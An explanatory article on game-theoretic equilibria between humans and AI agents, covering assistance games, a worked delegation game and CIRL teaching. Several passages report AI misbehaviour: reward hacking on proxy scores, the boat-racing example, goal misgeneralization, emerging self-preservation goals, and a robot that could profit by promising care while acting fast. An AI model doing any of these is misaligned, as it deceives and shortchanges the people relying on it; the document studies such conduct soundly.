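# Equilibria in human-robot games when the robot's reward matches or departs from the human's

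## Players, payoffs and what counts as a solution

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on everyone's choices. Researchers in artificial intelligence use it to model a person who relies on a machine that acts by its own policy, such as a household robot, a coding assistant, or a program that buys or bargains for its owner. The two players are the human (H) and the robot (R), where "robot" means any AI system of this kind.

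The robot is *aligned* if its payoff equals the human's in every outcome, and *misaligned* if the two payoffs differ in at least one. The human's payoff depends on the robot's objective, but also on what each player expects of the other, who commits first and what each knows. An aligned robot can therefore leave her with less than the two could have achieved together, and a misaligned one makes her worse off only where the difference in payoffs changes what either player does.

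### The basic vocabulary

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* opens with two hunters who have lost sight of each other. Each can stay on the trail of a deer, which takes two people to catch, or leave it and catch a hare alone. The hunters are the *players*. A *policy*, called a *strategy* in most of the literature, is a rule for what to do in every situation that might arise, such as "walk if it is dry, take the bus if it rains". A *payoff* is the number a player is assumed to maximise. Here a share of the deer is worth 2, a hare 1 and catching nothing 0.

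A *best response* is a policy that gives a player the highest payoff against a fixed policy of the other player. If the partner stays on the deer, the best response is to stay too, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. If the partner has gone for a hare, the best response is to do the same, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each policy is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by switching alone. Driving on the left in Britain is a Nash equilibrium because no single driver does better on the right while everybody else drives on the left.

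In a *leader-follower equilibrium*, also called a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits to a policy and the other best-responds to it. The follower must know about the commitment, so moving first in time is not enough to make a player the leader. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives the example of a firm that settles its marketing campaign months before a rival does, but in secret. The firm is not a leader because the rival cannot respond to a decision it doesn't know about. In another example from the article, Cortez burned his ships where the Aztecs could see them, so they could respond to his commitment.

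*Private information* is what one player knows and the other does not. The seller of a used car knows whether the gearbox is bad, while the buyer has only a *prior belief*, a set of probabilities held before seeing any evidence, such as a one-in-five chance that it is bad. A player with such beliefs calculates the *expected payoff* of an action by multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding the results. A hunter who thinks the partner will stay on the deer with probability 0.8 expects 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.6 from staying, against a certain 1 from the hare. If the hunter puts that probability below one half, the hare is better, even though the payoffs are the same.

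Each player's payoffs have their own scale. A human payoff of 8 and a robot payoff of 4 do not mean that the human is twice as well off, and doubling all the robot's payoffs would not change its choices.

### The best pair of policies and the equilibrium

The encyclopedia's article also contains a small abstract game in which each concept introduced so far gives a different result. Let the human choose a, b or c and the robot x or y. Each cell lists her payoff first.

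| | Robot: x | Robot: y |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: a** | 4, 3 | 8, 4 |
| **Human: b** | 5, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **Human: c** | 3, 1 | 9, 0 |

The *optimal policy pair* is the pair with the highest expected human payoff. Here it is (c, y), which gives the human 9. It is not a Nash equilibrium, because the robot gets 0 from y and would get 1 by switching to x. The human's best response to x is b, and the robot's best response to b is x, which gives it 2 rather than 1. So (b, x) is a Nash equilibrium, the only one in which neither player randomises, and it gives the human 5.

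Now suppose she commits first. If she commits to a, the robot chooses between payoffs of 3 and 4 and picks y, which gives her 8. Committing to b would give her 5 and committing to c only 3, so she commits to a. The robot also does better, getting 4 instead of 2. But the commitment has to be binding, because once the robot has chosen y, she would rather switch to c, and a robot that foresees the switch will not choose y.

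Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, define both concepts formally. If u is the human's payoff and v is the robot's, a pair of policies (h, r) is a Nash equilibrium when u(h, r) ≥ u(h′, r) for every policy h′ available to the human and v(h, r) ≥ v(h, r′) for every policy r′ available to the robot. In the leader-follower version, the human chooses and announces h, knowing that the robot will play a best response r. They also assume a rule for which response the robot selects when several are equally good for it, because the choice may greatly affect the human's payoff.

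When the robot's payoff equals the human's, the game is a *common-payoff game*, and the optimal pair is always an equilibrium, because if either player could gain by switching, both would gain, and the pair would not be optimal. But an equilibrium need not be optimal. If we replace the robot's payoffs in the table with the human's, (c, y), worth 9, becomes an equilibrium, but (b, x), worth 5, remains one.

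*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduces the best-known model of an aligned robot. The model is a common-payoff game, CIRL for short and now often called an *assistance game*, in which only the human knows the *reward parameter* θ that encodes what she wants, and the robot starts from a prior over θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues write that optimal solutions of this game "maximize human reward", which is true almost by definition because hers is the only reward in the game. But this claim applies to the optimal pair of policies, which is the best the two players could do if they could agree on everything before she learns θ. Real players face coordination problems and have to guess at each other's policies. The researchers warn that computing the optimal pair is "not the same as 'solving' a CIRL game", and they add in their conclusion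 that the computation assumes someone can program both actors, which is "clearly infeasible in reality".

The maximum expected payoff is also an average over the prior on what people want. Suppose nine people in ten want tea, the tenth wants coffee, and the robot has to pour before anyone can speak. If the right drink counts as 1 and the wrong one as 0, always pouring tea is optimal, with an expected payoff of 0.9. The coffee drinker gets 0, even though the robot is perfectly aligned and its policy is optimal.

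### Payoffs that predict and payoffs that measure welfare

Discussions of AI alignment often conflate three questions about a table like the one above: which numbers predict what the robot will do, which numbers measure how well the human fares, and which solution concept identifies the cell the players will reach.

Confusion over what payoffs mean predates AI. Economists once took utility to mean felt satisfaction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard meaning since the 1950s has been whatever an agent's behaviour consistently makes more probable, so theorists can apply the mathematics to a bee or a firm as readily as to a person. They can apply it to a robot just as easily, without assuming anything about what goes on inside it. But utility defined this way does not necessarily measure what is good for anyone.

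Tang and Xu (2025), in *AI Plays?*, build the separation into the payoff itself. They follow the economist John Harsanyi, who distinguished a person's actual preferences from the "true" ones she would have under ideal conditions, and write

p = δU + (1 − δ)D,

where U is the payoff from true preferences, D is a distortion (anger, guilt, error) and δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on U. The number p predicts behaviour. The number U measures welfare.

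One of their examples is a prisoner's dilemma between two loyal friends. In true payoffs, U, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. An analyst using only U would predict defection, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Now suppose guilt adds a distortion of −1 for defecting, and δ is 0.4. Against a cooperating friend, cooperation yields p = 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 and defection yields 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 = 1.0. Against a defecting friend, the figures are 0 and −0.2. Both friends therefore cooperate, and their welfare, measured by U, is 3 each. The analyst needs p to predict their behaviour and U to measure their welfare.

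Tang and Xu have human irrationality in mind, and they leave open what an AI's payoff function is. The two roles of a payoff are easier to separate for a robot, because the payoff that drives its behaviour and the payoff that measures success belong to different parties. Below, the human's payoff expresses her true preferences, except in cases without that assumption.

Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, gives a current economic version. A firm's owner hands computing capacity to an AI agent. The agent's payoff is the firm's expected profit plus a *proxy score*, such as credit for passing an evaluation without solving the intended problem, which the owner does not value. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose there are 10 units of capacity, each unit of useful work earns a profit of 1, and diverting b units earns a score of 4 × ln(1 + b).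 At the margin, diversion adds 4/(1 + b) to the score per unit and reduces profit by 1, so the agent stops at b = 3, where the two are equal. Compared with no diversion, the agent's payoff rises from 10 to about 12.5 and the owner's falls from 10 to 7.

Pinter then assumes that diversion raises the risk of a loss that reduces everyone's profits but doesn't affect the proxy score. If the owner expects to keep only 80% of profits, useful work counts for less in the agent's payoff, so diversion rises to b = 4 and the owner's expected profit is 0.8 × 6 = 4.8. Because each agent's diversion depends on a risk that all the agents create, the same payoffs can support one equilibrium with little diversion and another with a lot.

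### Where the difference comes from

Economists studied diverging payoffs long before roboticists did, under the name *principal-agent problem*. A principal, such as an employer, delegates work to an agent, such as an employee, whose actions she cannot fully observe or dictate. The agent is a person with his own desires. Economists address the problem with a contract that changes what he gains from each action.

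Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, recall a case in which selling the project to the agent fully aligns his incentives with the principal's. Suppose effort costs the agent 30 and raises the project's return from 50 to 100. On a flat wage, he has no reason to make the effort. If he has bought the project for 60, he ends up with 100 − 60 − 30 = 10 if he works and 50 − 60 = −10 if he doesn't, so he works. The principal receives 60, more than the 50 an idle agent would have produced. This solution requires an agent who is risk-neutral and can afford the project, and in general no contract does as well.

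A robot has no initial desires that incentives must overcome. Its preferences are "much more of a blank slate", as Hadfield-Menell (2021) writes in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*. The CIRL paper concluded that misalignment in AI comes entirely from missing information, because people could program in the correct reward function if they could characterise it. Mostly, they can't. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points and never finish the race. Points were a *proxy reward*, a stated or learned reward that stands in for the human's true preferences and may omit part of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such gaps are routine, for much the same reasons as gaps in contracts: designers cannot think of every contingency, thinking costs money, and nobody yet knows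 how to make a machine learn some of the things people care about. When a robot runs on the wrong reward, the economist's principal–agent model still applies, because each player pursues its own payoff even at the other's expense.

The 2016 account is too narrow in one respect, because a system can competently pursue an undesired goal even when the specification is correct, as Shah, Varma and colleagues showed in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The reward was correct, but a different payoff best predicts the agent's behaviour. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies economists' principal-agent model to AI agents, on the ground that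 custom reward signals have not stopped self-preservation goals from emerging.

Calculating an equilibrium requires only the payoff values, not the origin of the gap, but the origin affects how to close the gap. A robot that maximises the human's payoff but is unsure of θ will do better once it learns θ. If the robot instead has a fixed payoff that differs from hers, telling it what she wants helps her only to the extent that its payoff already gives weight to her wishes.

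### Which solution describes actual play

Real players may not reach an equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors the Nash equilibrium is to choose each move with probability one third, but people deviate from this, for example by favouring rock on the first move. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs*, had language models play the same 15 programmed opponents that 411 people had faced, with 3 points for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. Equilibrium play averages (3 + 0 − 1)/3, or about 0.67 points a round, against any opponent. Some of the programs followed a fixed pattern 90% of the time, and a player who spots the pattern can expect at least 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 = 2.6 points a round. The strongest models won more often than the people did, and Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage to richer models of the opponent.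 So a capable robot may well best-respond to the human's actual habits instead of to her equilibrium policy, which benefits her only if the robot's payoff is close to hers.

Cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium when a game has no last round, because each player keeps cooperating for fear of losing the other's cooperation. This helps reconcile two results on repeated games. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) reports that language-model agents tend to cooperate instead of settling into Nash equilibrium if the prompt mentions several rounds and makes clear that one side's gain is not the other's loss. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) proves that agents end up near a Nash equilibrium in infinitely repeated play if they learn to forecast their opponents and respond well to those forecasts.

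That reasoning fails when the players know which round is last. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both players get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Defecting in round ten scores more whatever the other player does, and there is no later round to punish it in. Both players should therefore defect in round ten. Since round ten is then settled, the same holds for round nine, and so on back to the first round. This is called *backward induction*. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated at all. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated in 57% of final rounds, whereas people typically cooperate in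 10 to 20%.

The same models came close to the theoretical benchmarks in games of pure competition and coordination, so general incompetence does not explain the spread. Affonso offers two readings of the final-round cooperation and cannot decide between them. The model's behaviour may put weight on fairness, which would mean that the points in the prompt were never its payoff. Or the payoffs may be right and the solution concept wrong, because the model does not apply backward induction to cooperation. One way to test this would be to spell out the backward reasoning in the prompt, which should change the play only if the second reading is correct.

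## A delegation game with an aligned and a misaligned robot

The delegation game is a constructed example, with numbers that keep the arithmetic short.

A human has accounts to finish by the evening. She can delegate the job to a robot or do it herself. At the same moment, without seeing her choice, the robot chooses to be careful or fast. If she delegates, a careful robot gets the accounts right and a fast one leaves errors in them. If she does the job herself, the robot only fetches documents for her, and a careful robot keeps her waiting. Her payoffs are:

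| | Robot: careful | Robot: fast |
|---|---|---|
| **Human: delegates** | 10 | 2 |
| **Human: does it herself** | 4 | 5 |

### One payoff, two equilibria

When the robot is aligned, each number in the table is the payoff to both players. If the human delegates, the robot's best response is to be careful, for 10 instead of 2. If the robot is careful, her best response is to delegate, for 10 instead of 4. Delegate/careful is therefore a Nash equilibrium. But if she does the job herself, the robot does better to be fast (5 instead of 4), and if the robot is fast, she does better to do the job herself (5 instead of 2). Self/fast is therefore also an equilibrium, with a payoff of only 5 each. From here on, "the good equilibrium" means delegate/careful and "the bad equilibrium" means self/fast.

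In another equilibrium, both players randomise. If the human delegates with probability p, being careful gives the robot 10p + 4(1 − p) = 4 + 6p and being fast gives it 2p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 3p, which are equal at p = 1/9. If the robot is careful with probability q, delegating gives the human 2 + 8q and doing the job herself gives her 5 − q, which are equal at q = 1/3. At these probabilities, neither player gains by switching, and both expect 14/3 (about 4.67), which is less than in the bad equilibrium.

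The same two numbers measure how much trust the good equilibrium needs. She should delegate if she thinks the robot will be careful with probability above 1/3, and the robot should be careful if the probability that she delegates is above 1/9. Both thresholds are low, but a pair with a bad history can fail to meet them. After months of doing the accounts herself next to a fast robot, she has no reason to expect care, nor does the robot have reason to expect delegation. The payoff falls from 5 to 2 if she alone changes her policy, and to 4 if only the robot does.

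The players can also expect different equilibria. If the human expects the good equilibrium and the robot expects the bad one, she delegates to a fast robot. Both get 2, the lowest number in the table, even though their payoffs are identical.

The good equilibrium follows from a general rule that the optimal pair of strategies in a common-payoff game is always an equilibrium. To prove this, let u be the shared payoff and let (h\*, r\*) maximise it, so that u(h\*, r\*) ≥ u(h, r) for every pair (h, r). Setting r = r\* shows that h\* is a best response to r\*, and setting h = h\* shows that r\* is a best response to h\*. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) credits this "obvious point" to the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner.

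The bad equilibrium shows that the converse is false. In an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing only its own policy, but going from 5 to 10 requires both players to change their policies at once.

Sometimes there are several optimal pairs, and the players have to pick the same one. When Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced assistance games, they left this problem for later work and referred readers to *Sequential Optimality and Coordination in Multiagent Systems* (Boutilier, 1999). Suppose the human and the robot have to meet at one of two doors, and get 10 if they choose the same door and 0 otherwise. Going to the doors is worth 10 if they have a convention for which door to choose, but only 5 on average if each picks at random. If the human also has a safe alternative worth 7, whether she should take it depends on whether they have a convention, which the payoff table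 doesn't show.

Boutilier deals with this by including the state of the coordination mechanism in the description of the situation, so that agents can work out whether a coordination problem is worth entering. If agents follow the rule "choose at random until the choices match, then keep to that door", they earn an expected 10n − 10(1 − 1/2ⁿ) over n rounds. This is 12.5 over two rounds, compared with 14 from the safe alternative, and 21.25 over three rounds, compared with 21. The doors are therefore the better choice from three rounds on.

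### A bonus for speed

Now suppose the robot also gets a bonus b whenever it is fast, perhaps because its developer rewards it for completing more tasks per hour. The human's payoffs stay the same. The robot gets 10 from delegate/careful, 2 + b from delegate/fast, 4 from self/careful and 5 + b from self/fast.

If she delegates, the robot is careful as long as 10 is more than 2 + b, so the bonus b must be below 8. For any such bonus, delegate/careful remains an equilibrium, and she still gets 10 in it. Above 8, the robot does better to be fast whatever she does. Her best response is then to do the job herself, so self/fast is the only equilibrium left and her payoff drops from 10 to 5.

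Smaller bonuses still raise how confident the robot must be that the human will delegate. It should be careful only if the probability that she delegates is above (1 + b)/9, which is 1/9 without a bonus, 1/2 at b = 3.5 and 8/9 at b = 7. So a human and robot who would have reached the good equilibrium if the robot were aligned may miss it well before b reaches 8.

The threshold also moves if one player commits first and the other sees that commitment before choosing. If the robot commits to being careful, the human delegates and the robot gets 10. If it commits to being fast, she does the job herself and the robot gets 5 + b. Once b exceeds 5, the robot therefore does better by committing to being fast, and the human's payoff drops from 10 to 5. Committing to a random mixture of careful and fast never gives the robot a higher payoff than the better of these two commitments. If the human commits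 first, she can delegate and rely on a careful response up to b = 8. The table gives her payoff in each case, leaving out the equilibrium in which the players randomise.

| Bonus b | Both choose at once | Human commits first | Robot commits first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 10 or 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Between 5 and 8 | 10 or 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Above 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Between 5 and 8, the two players prefer different equilibria, and whichever leads gets the one it prefers. Similarly, Peters, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2020) note in *Inference-Based Strategy Alignment for General-Sum Differential Games* that leader-follower models of human-robot interaction can make the leader undesirably aggressive.

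So far the human has known b. Suppose instead that she wrongly believes it is 0 and expects the good equilibrium, so she delegates. If b is below 8 and the robot expects her to delegate, her mistake is harmless and she gets 10. If b is above 8, the robot is fast and she gets 2. Misalignment alone would have reduced her payoff by 5, and not knowing about it reduces it by another 3. She would avoid that further loss if she could see the robot's speed before deciding, or if she were suspicious enough not to delegate. But if the robot is careful whenever b is below 8, delegating remains her best choice until she puts the chance that b is above 8 at more than two thirds.

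### When every equilibrium is optimal

With an aligned robot, the bad equilibrium depends on the players choosing at the same time. If the human moves first and the robot sees her choice, the robot will be careful if she delegates and fast if she doesn't. She is then choosing between payoffs of 10 and 5, so she delegates. The same reasoning works for any number of moves, as long as the players share a payoff and see everything that has happened. Whoever moves last picks the action that is best for both. The player before that expects this and picks the move that leads to the best outcome, and so on back to the first move, so the players reach the optimum.

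Solving the game backwards is essential because there is another Nash equilibrium, worth 5, in which the human does the job herself and the robot's policy is to be fast whatever she does. She gains nothing by delegating to a fast robot, and the robot gains nothing by changing its policy, because she never delegates. Backward reasoning excludes this equilibrium, since the robot would do better to be careful if she did delegate.

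Full observation is also essential. Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues (2015), in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies*, describe dynamic programming, the general method for working backwards, as the most convenient approach for teams in which later movers know everything that earlier movers knew. They report that no systematic method works in every case for other teams whose members' actions affect what their teammates know. An assistance game belongs to this harder group if the human moves first, because she acts on a reward parameter θ that the robot doesn't know.

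Suppose the robot from the earlier example is again pouring drinks for people, nine in ten of whom want tea, but each person now presses one of two buttons before it pours. If people press left for tea and right for coffee and the robot pours accordingly, everyone gets the right drink and the payoff is 1. Now suppose people press at random and the robot always pours tea. The robot can't do better, because random presses carry no information about what people want, and nobody can do better by pressing differently, because the robot ignores the buttons. This is an equilibrium with a payoff of 0.9, and working backwards does not rule it out.

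Commitment has the same effect as moving first in full view. Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* that in games of common interest the optimal equilibrium is also the leader-follower equilibrium, whichever player leads. If an aligned robot visibly commits to being careful, the human delegates. The players don't need a rule for breaking ties, because responses that are equally good for the follower are equally good for the leader. However, finding the best pair of strategies to commit to can be computationally intractable.

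The follower also has to know the payoffs. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Human Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Nath and colleagues, 2017) studies a common-payoff game in which the robot moves first and the human best-responds according to her possibly mistaken idea of the payoffs. In its table-clearing example, the human doesn't know that the robot cannot lift a full water bottle at the far end, or that it may knock a bin off the table. The robot can fail on purpose early on so that she finds out and adapts. In an experiment with human subjects, this model led to significantly better team performance than policies that assumed people would adapt completely to the robot.

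The delegation game shows when such a lesson is worthwhile. Suppose the human believes that delegating to a careful robot is worth 3 instead of 10, and has the other payoffs right. If the robot is careful, she does the job herself and both get 4, so in a single round an aligned robot does better by being fast and getting 5. But suppose that, each time she sees it being careful, she learns the true payoff with probability α before she acts. Over T rounds, trying care first is worthwhile if α is above 1/(5T + 1), which is 1/6 for a single round and about 2% for ten.

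Players who can't see each other's moves get no help from order or commitment. For them, Radner proved in 1962 that the shape of the payoff can be enough. His theorem covers *static teams*, in which what each player observes depends on chance and never on what another player does. Sanjari and Yüksel (2018), in *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams*, state it for costs. In terms of payoffs, a set of policies is optimal for the team if four conditions hold:

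- For almost every state of the world, the shared payoff is concave and differentiable in the actions of all players taken together.
- The expected payoff has a finite upper bound over all possible policies.
- The expected payoff is *locally finite* at these policies, which means roughly that it stays finite when the players change them slightly.
- The policies are *stationary*: their expected payoff is finite, and with probability one, the derivative of each player's expected payoff with respect to that player's own action, given what the player has observed, is zero.

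A payoff is concave if averaging two joint actions always gives at least the average of their payoffs, so its graph has the shape of a single hill, possibly with a flat top. Actions here are numbers, or lists of numbers, without upper or lower limits. No player can gain by a small change at an equilibrium, so if the derivatives exist there, they are zero and the equilibrium is stationary. Along the straight line from the equilibrium policies to any others, the expected payoff therefore starts with a slope of zero. Because the payoff is concave, it never rises along that line, so no other policies have a higher expected payoff.

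Local finiteness was too restrictive for some applications, and Krainak, Speyer and Marcus later replaced it with a weaker condition. Yüksel and Saldi (2016) present the version with this weaker condition in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, and add that the optimal policies are unique if the payoff is strictly concave.

In one example that meets the conditions, a human and a robot bring x and y sacks of flour to a bakery from different depots. Fractions of a sack are allowed. The bakery needs θ sacks, which is 4 or 8 with equal probability. The human knows θ, but the robot never learns it. The payoff is −(x + y − θ)² − x² − y², which penalises both a wrong total and effort. Setting the derivatives to zero gives x = (θ − y)/2 for the human and y = (6 − average x)/2 for the robot. The only solution is y = 2, with x = 1 when the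 bakery needs 4 sacks and x = 3 when it needs 8. The expected payoff is −14, and by Radner's theorem no other pair of policies does better.

The delegation game does not meet the theorem's conditions because its actions are discrete, and de Waal and van Schuppen (2000) explain in *A Class of Team Problems with Discrete Action Spaces* that the theorem relies on continuous ones. Treating the probabilities p and q as the actions doesn't help, because the expected payoff, 5 − 3p − q + 9pq, is differentiable but not concave. Both derivatives are zero at p = 1/9 and q = 1/3, but this point is a saddle. Raising both probabilities by t increases the payoff by 9t², while raising one by t and lowering the other by t decreases it by 9t².

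Concavity without differentiability also doesn't guarantee that every equilibrium is optimal. Suppose the human and the robot lift opposite ends of a table to heights x and y of up to 10, and their shared payoff is the height of the lower end. This payoff is concave but has a kink wherever x = y. Lifting both ends to 5 is an equilibrium because neither player can increase the payoff alone, yet lifting both to 10 would double it.

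Emmons and colleagues prove a weaker result that does not require concavity. In a symmetric team, interchangeable players use the same policy, as identical taxis running the same software would. If no small change made by all interchangeable players together improves the shared payoff, the policies form a Nash equilibrium, so no single player can gain even by a large change. Suppose instead that one player could gain by switching to an action a, and that each of two interchangeable players shifts a probability of 0.01 to a. The chance that exactly one of them switches is about 0.02, and the chance that both do is 0.0001. With small enough shifts, the gain from single switches outweighs any harm from double ones, so the small joint change would improve the shared payoff, which contradicts the assumption that no such change does.

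Emmons and colleagues do not prove that such an equilibrium is the best available. In their example, one group of passengers has to go home and another to work, and each of two identical taxis chooses a destination. The payoff is 2 if the taxis split up and 1 if they don't. The best symmetric policy is for both to toss a coin, which gives an expected payoff of 1.5. This is an equilibrium, because neither taxi can improve the expected payoff while the other tosses a coin. But it is fragile, because if one taxi becomes slightly more likely to go home, the other does better to go to work every time. Apart from games with certain ties, they show that a symmetric local optimum withstands small joint changes of this kind only if no player randomises. In their tests on games with random payoffs, the best symmetric solution did not withstand such changes in 36% to 60% of games.

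The human and the robot have different roles in the delegation game, so they are not interchangeable and each may have its own policy. The theorem still applies, but it shows only that a local optimum is an equilibrium. It does not rule out the bad equilibrium, which is a local optimum. At p = 0 and q = 0 the payoff 5 − 3p − q + 9pq equals 5, and any small increase in p, q or both lowers it. A learning algorithm that starts near this point and improves both policies in small steps will end at a payoff of 5.

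### Learning which equilibrium people are playing

A robot that joins people who have already settled into a pattern can try to infer it. Peters and colleagues simulated a robot and two people crossing an open space, where each pair has to pass on one side or the other. The robot computes many equilibria from different starting guesses, compares the motion each one predicts with what it sees, updates the probability of each, and follows the most likely one. In the simulations, the robot predicted people's paths more accurately than it did without this inference, and both the robot and the people did better on their own objectives.

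Suppose an aligned robot initially gives a probability of 0.1 to delegation. This is just below the threshold of 1/9 for being careful, so the robot would be fast. Then it sees the human clear her desk, which is four times as likely if she is about to delegate. The probability rises to 4/13, or about 0.31, and the robot should be careful. With a bonus of b = 3, the threshold would be 4/9, so the robot would be careful only after a second, independent cue of the same strength raised the probability to 0.64.

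This kind of inference prevents mismatches, but it doesn't improve the equilibrium. Peters and colleagues let the people choose the equilibrium and have the robot adapt to it. If she has been doing the accounts herself for months, a robot that infers this correctly will be fast, and both will keep getting 5.

All this may matter little in practice, because people rarely choose without conventions or communication. Peters and colleagues assume that the people in their model agree among themselves through subtle cues, but doubt that robots can pick up those cues or that humans and robots can easily explain their plans to each other. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues likewise treat the lack of a common language as a basic difficulty. This difficulty is much smaller for a robot that converses in ordinary language. Telling an aligned robot "I'll leave the accounts to you" is enough to reach the good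 equilibrium. The human has no reason to lie, because if she meant to do the job herself, she would want the robot to be fast.

The reply is therefore strong when b is below 5, where both players do best in the good equilibrium. Between 5 and 8, talking still settles which equilibrium they play, but the result depends on who talks. If the robot announces that it will be fast, the human does best to believe it and do the job herself, and she gets 5 instead of 10. Above 8, an announcement by the robot would help a human who wrongly trusts it to be careful. The robot gets 5 + b if she does the job herself and only 2 + b if she delegates, so admitting that it will be fast raises both payoffs. This would change if the robot also got a bonus of more than 3 for every job she delegated to it. It would then gain by promising care and being fast, and a human who knew its payoffs would have no reason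 to believe the promise.

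## Teaching a robot what to make: paperclips and staples

Both players knew the payoffs in the delegation game, but in an assistance game the robot does not know them and has to infer the human's preferences from her actions. This gives her a reason to choose actions the robot can learn from, even when other actions would be slightly better in themselves.

### The game in full

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL) game by these parts:

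- a set of world states s, which both players see;
- a set of actions a_H for the human and a set of actions a_R for the robot;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a_H, a_R), the probability of each next state given the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters θ;
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which is the same for both players;
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ) over the first state and the reward parameter, which both players know;
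- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

Chance draws the first state and θ from the prior, and only the human sees θ. At each step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The robot's policy can depend on all the states and actions so far, but not on the rewards, which could reveal θ. The payoff is the expected sum of rewards, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γᵗ. This sum includes no separate reward for teaching or learning, so the human teaches and the robot learns only when doing so raises their shared reward.

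The name CIRL comes from *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), an older technique that infers a person's reward function from their behaviour, assuming the behaviour is optimal or nearly so. A robot that used IRL to copy a person's reward might learn to want coffee in the morning. In CIRL, the robot learns that she wants coffee, and its aim is always to maximise her reward. The human's role changes too, because making herself a cup efficiently while the robot watches is a poor way to teach it to make coffee. The robot never sees, for instance, where she keeps the spare beans.

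### What the robot has to remember

Planning for a team is very hard in general because each member may see things the others don't, and then has to track what the others may have seen and what they believe about everyone else. General algorithms for such problems take doubly exponential time. CIRL games are easier because θ is the only thing that one player knows and the other doesn't.

The proof uses an imaginary coordinator that sees everything both players see, but not θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule that assigns an action to every possible θ, such as "make staples if θ is below one half, otherwise make paperclips". The human applies the rule to her own θ and takes the resulting action. The coordinator sees this action, works out which values of θ would have led to it, and updates its belief about θ by Bayes' rule.

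We can turn any pair of policies into instructions from such a coordinator, and the players can carry out any coordinator's plan by each simulating the coordinator. The best plan is therefore as good as the optimal policy pair. The coordinator is a single decision-maker facing a partly hidden state, (s, θ), with |S| × |Θ| possible values. This is a standard problem called a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In a POMDP, the decision-maker needs to remember only its current belief about the hidden state, because this belief determines the probability of everything that can happen next. The coordinator has seen exactly what the robot has seen, so the two have the same belief about θ. Some optimal policy pair therefore depends only on the current state, the robot's belief and, for the human, θ.

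With three actions and ten possible values of θ, the coordinator has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules to choose from at every step. Hadfield-Menell later showed that an algorithm can avoid searching through them all.

To update its belief with Bayes' rule, the robot needs the human's policy, meaning the probability of each of her actions given each θ. The coordinator knows this policy because it wrote it, but a real robot has to assume one.

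### Two items, then ninety

In the example by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the human first makes two staples, two paperclips, or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot starts with a uniform prior on θ between 0 and 1.

The robot's turn is easier to solve. If θ has mean m under the robot's belief, the expected reward is 90(1 − m) for making 90 staples, 90m for 90 paperclips, and 50 for 50 of each, whatever m is. The robot should therefore make staples if m is below 4/9, paperclips if m is above 5/9, and 50 of each in between. Only the mean matters because the reward is linear in θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, once the human has stopped acting, the robot's best policy is the one that would be best if θ were certain to equal its mean.

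Suppose the human acts as an expert working alone would, making two of whichever item she values more, or one of each if θ is exactly ½. If she makes two staples, the robot infers that θ lies between 0 and ½, with a mean of ¼, so it makes 90 staples. Likewise, it makes 90 paperclips if she makes two paperclips, and 50 of each if she makes one of each. For θ below ½, the total value is 92(1 − θ), which averages 92 × ¾ = 69. By symmetry, the average above ½ is also 69.

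Now let her take the robot's responses into account. She is really choosing between three totals:

| She makes | The robot makes | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − θ) |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92θ |

Staples and the mixture are equally good when 92(1 − θ) = 51, which gives θ = 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the mixture and paperclips are equally good at θ = 51/92, or about 0.554. Between these values she should make one of each. If θ is 0.49, making one of each instead of two staples lowers the value of her own items by 0.02 but raises the value of the robot's output from 45.9 to 50.

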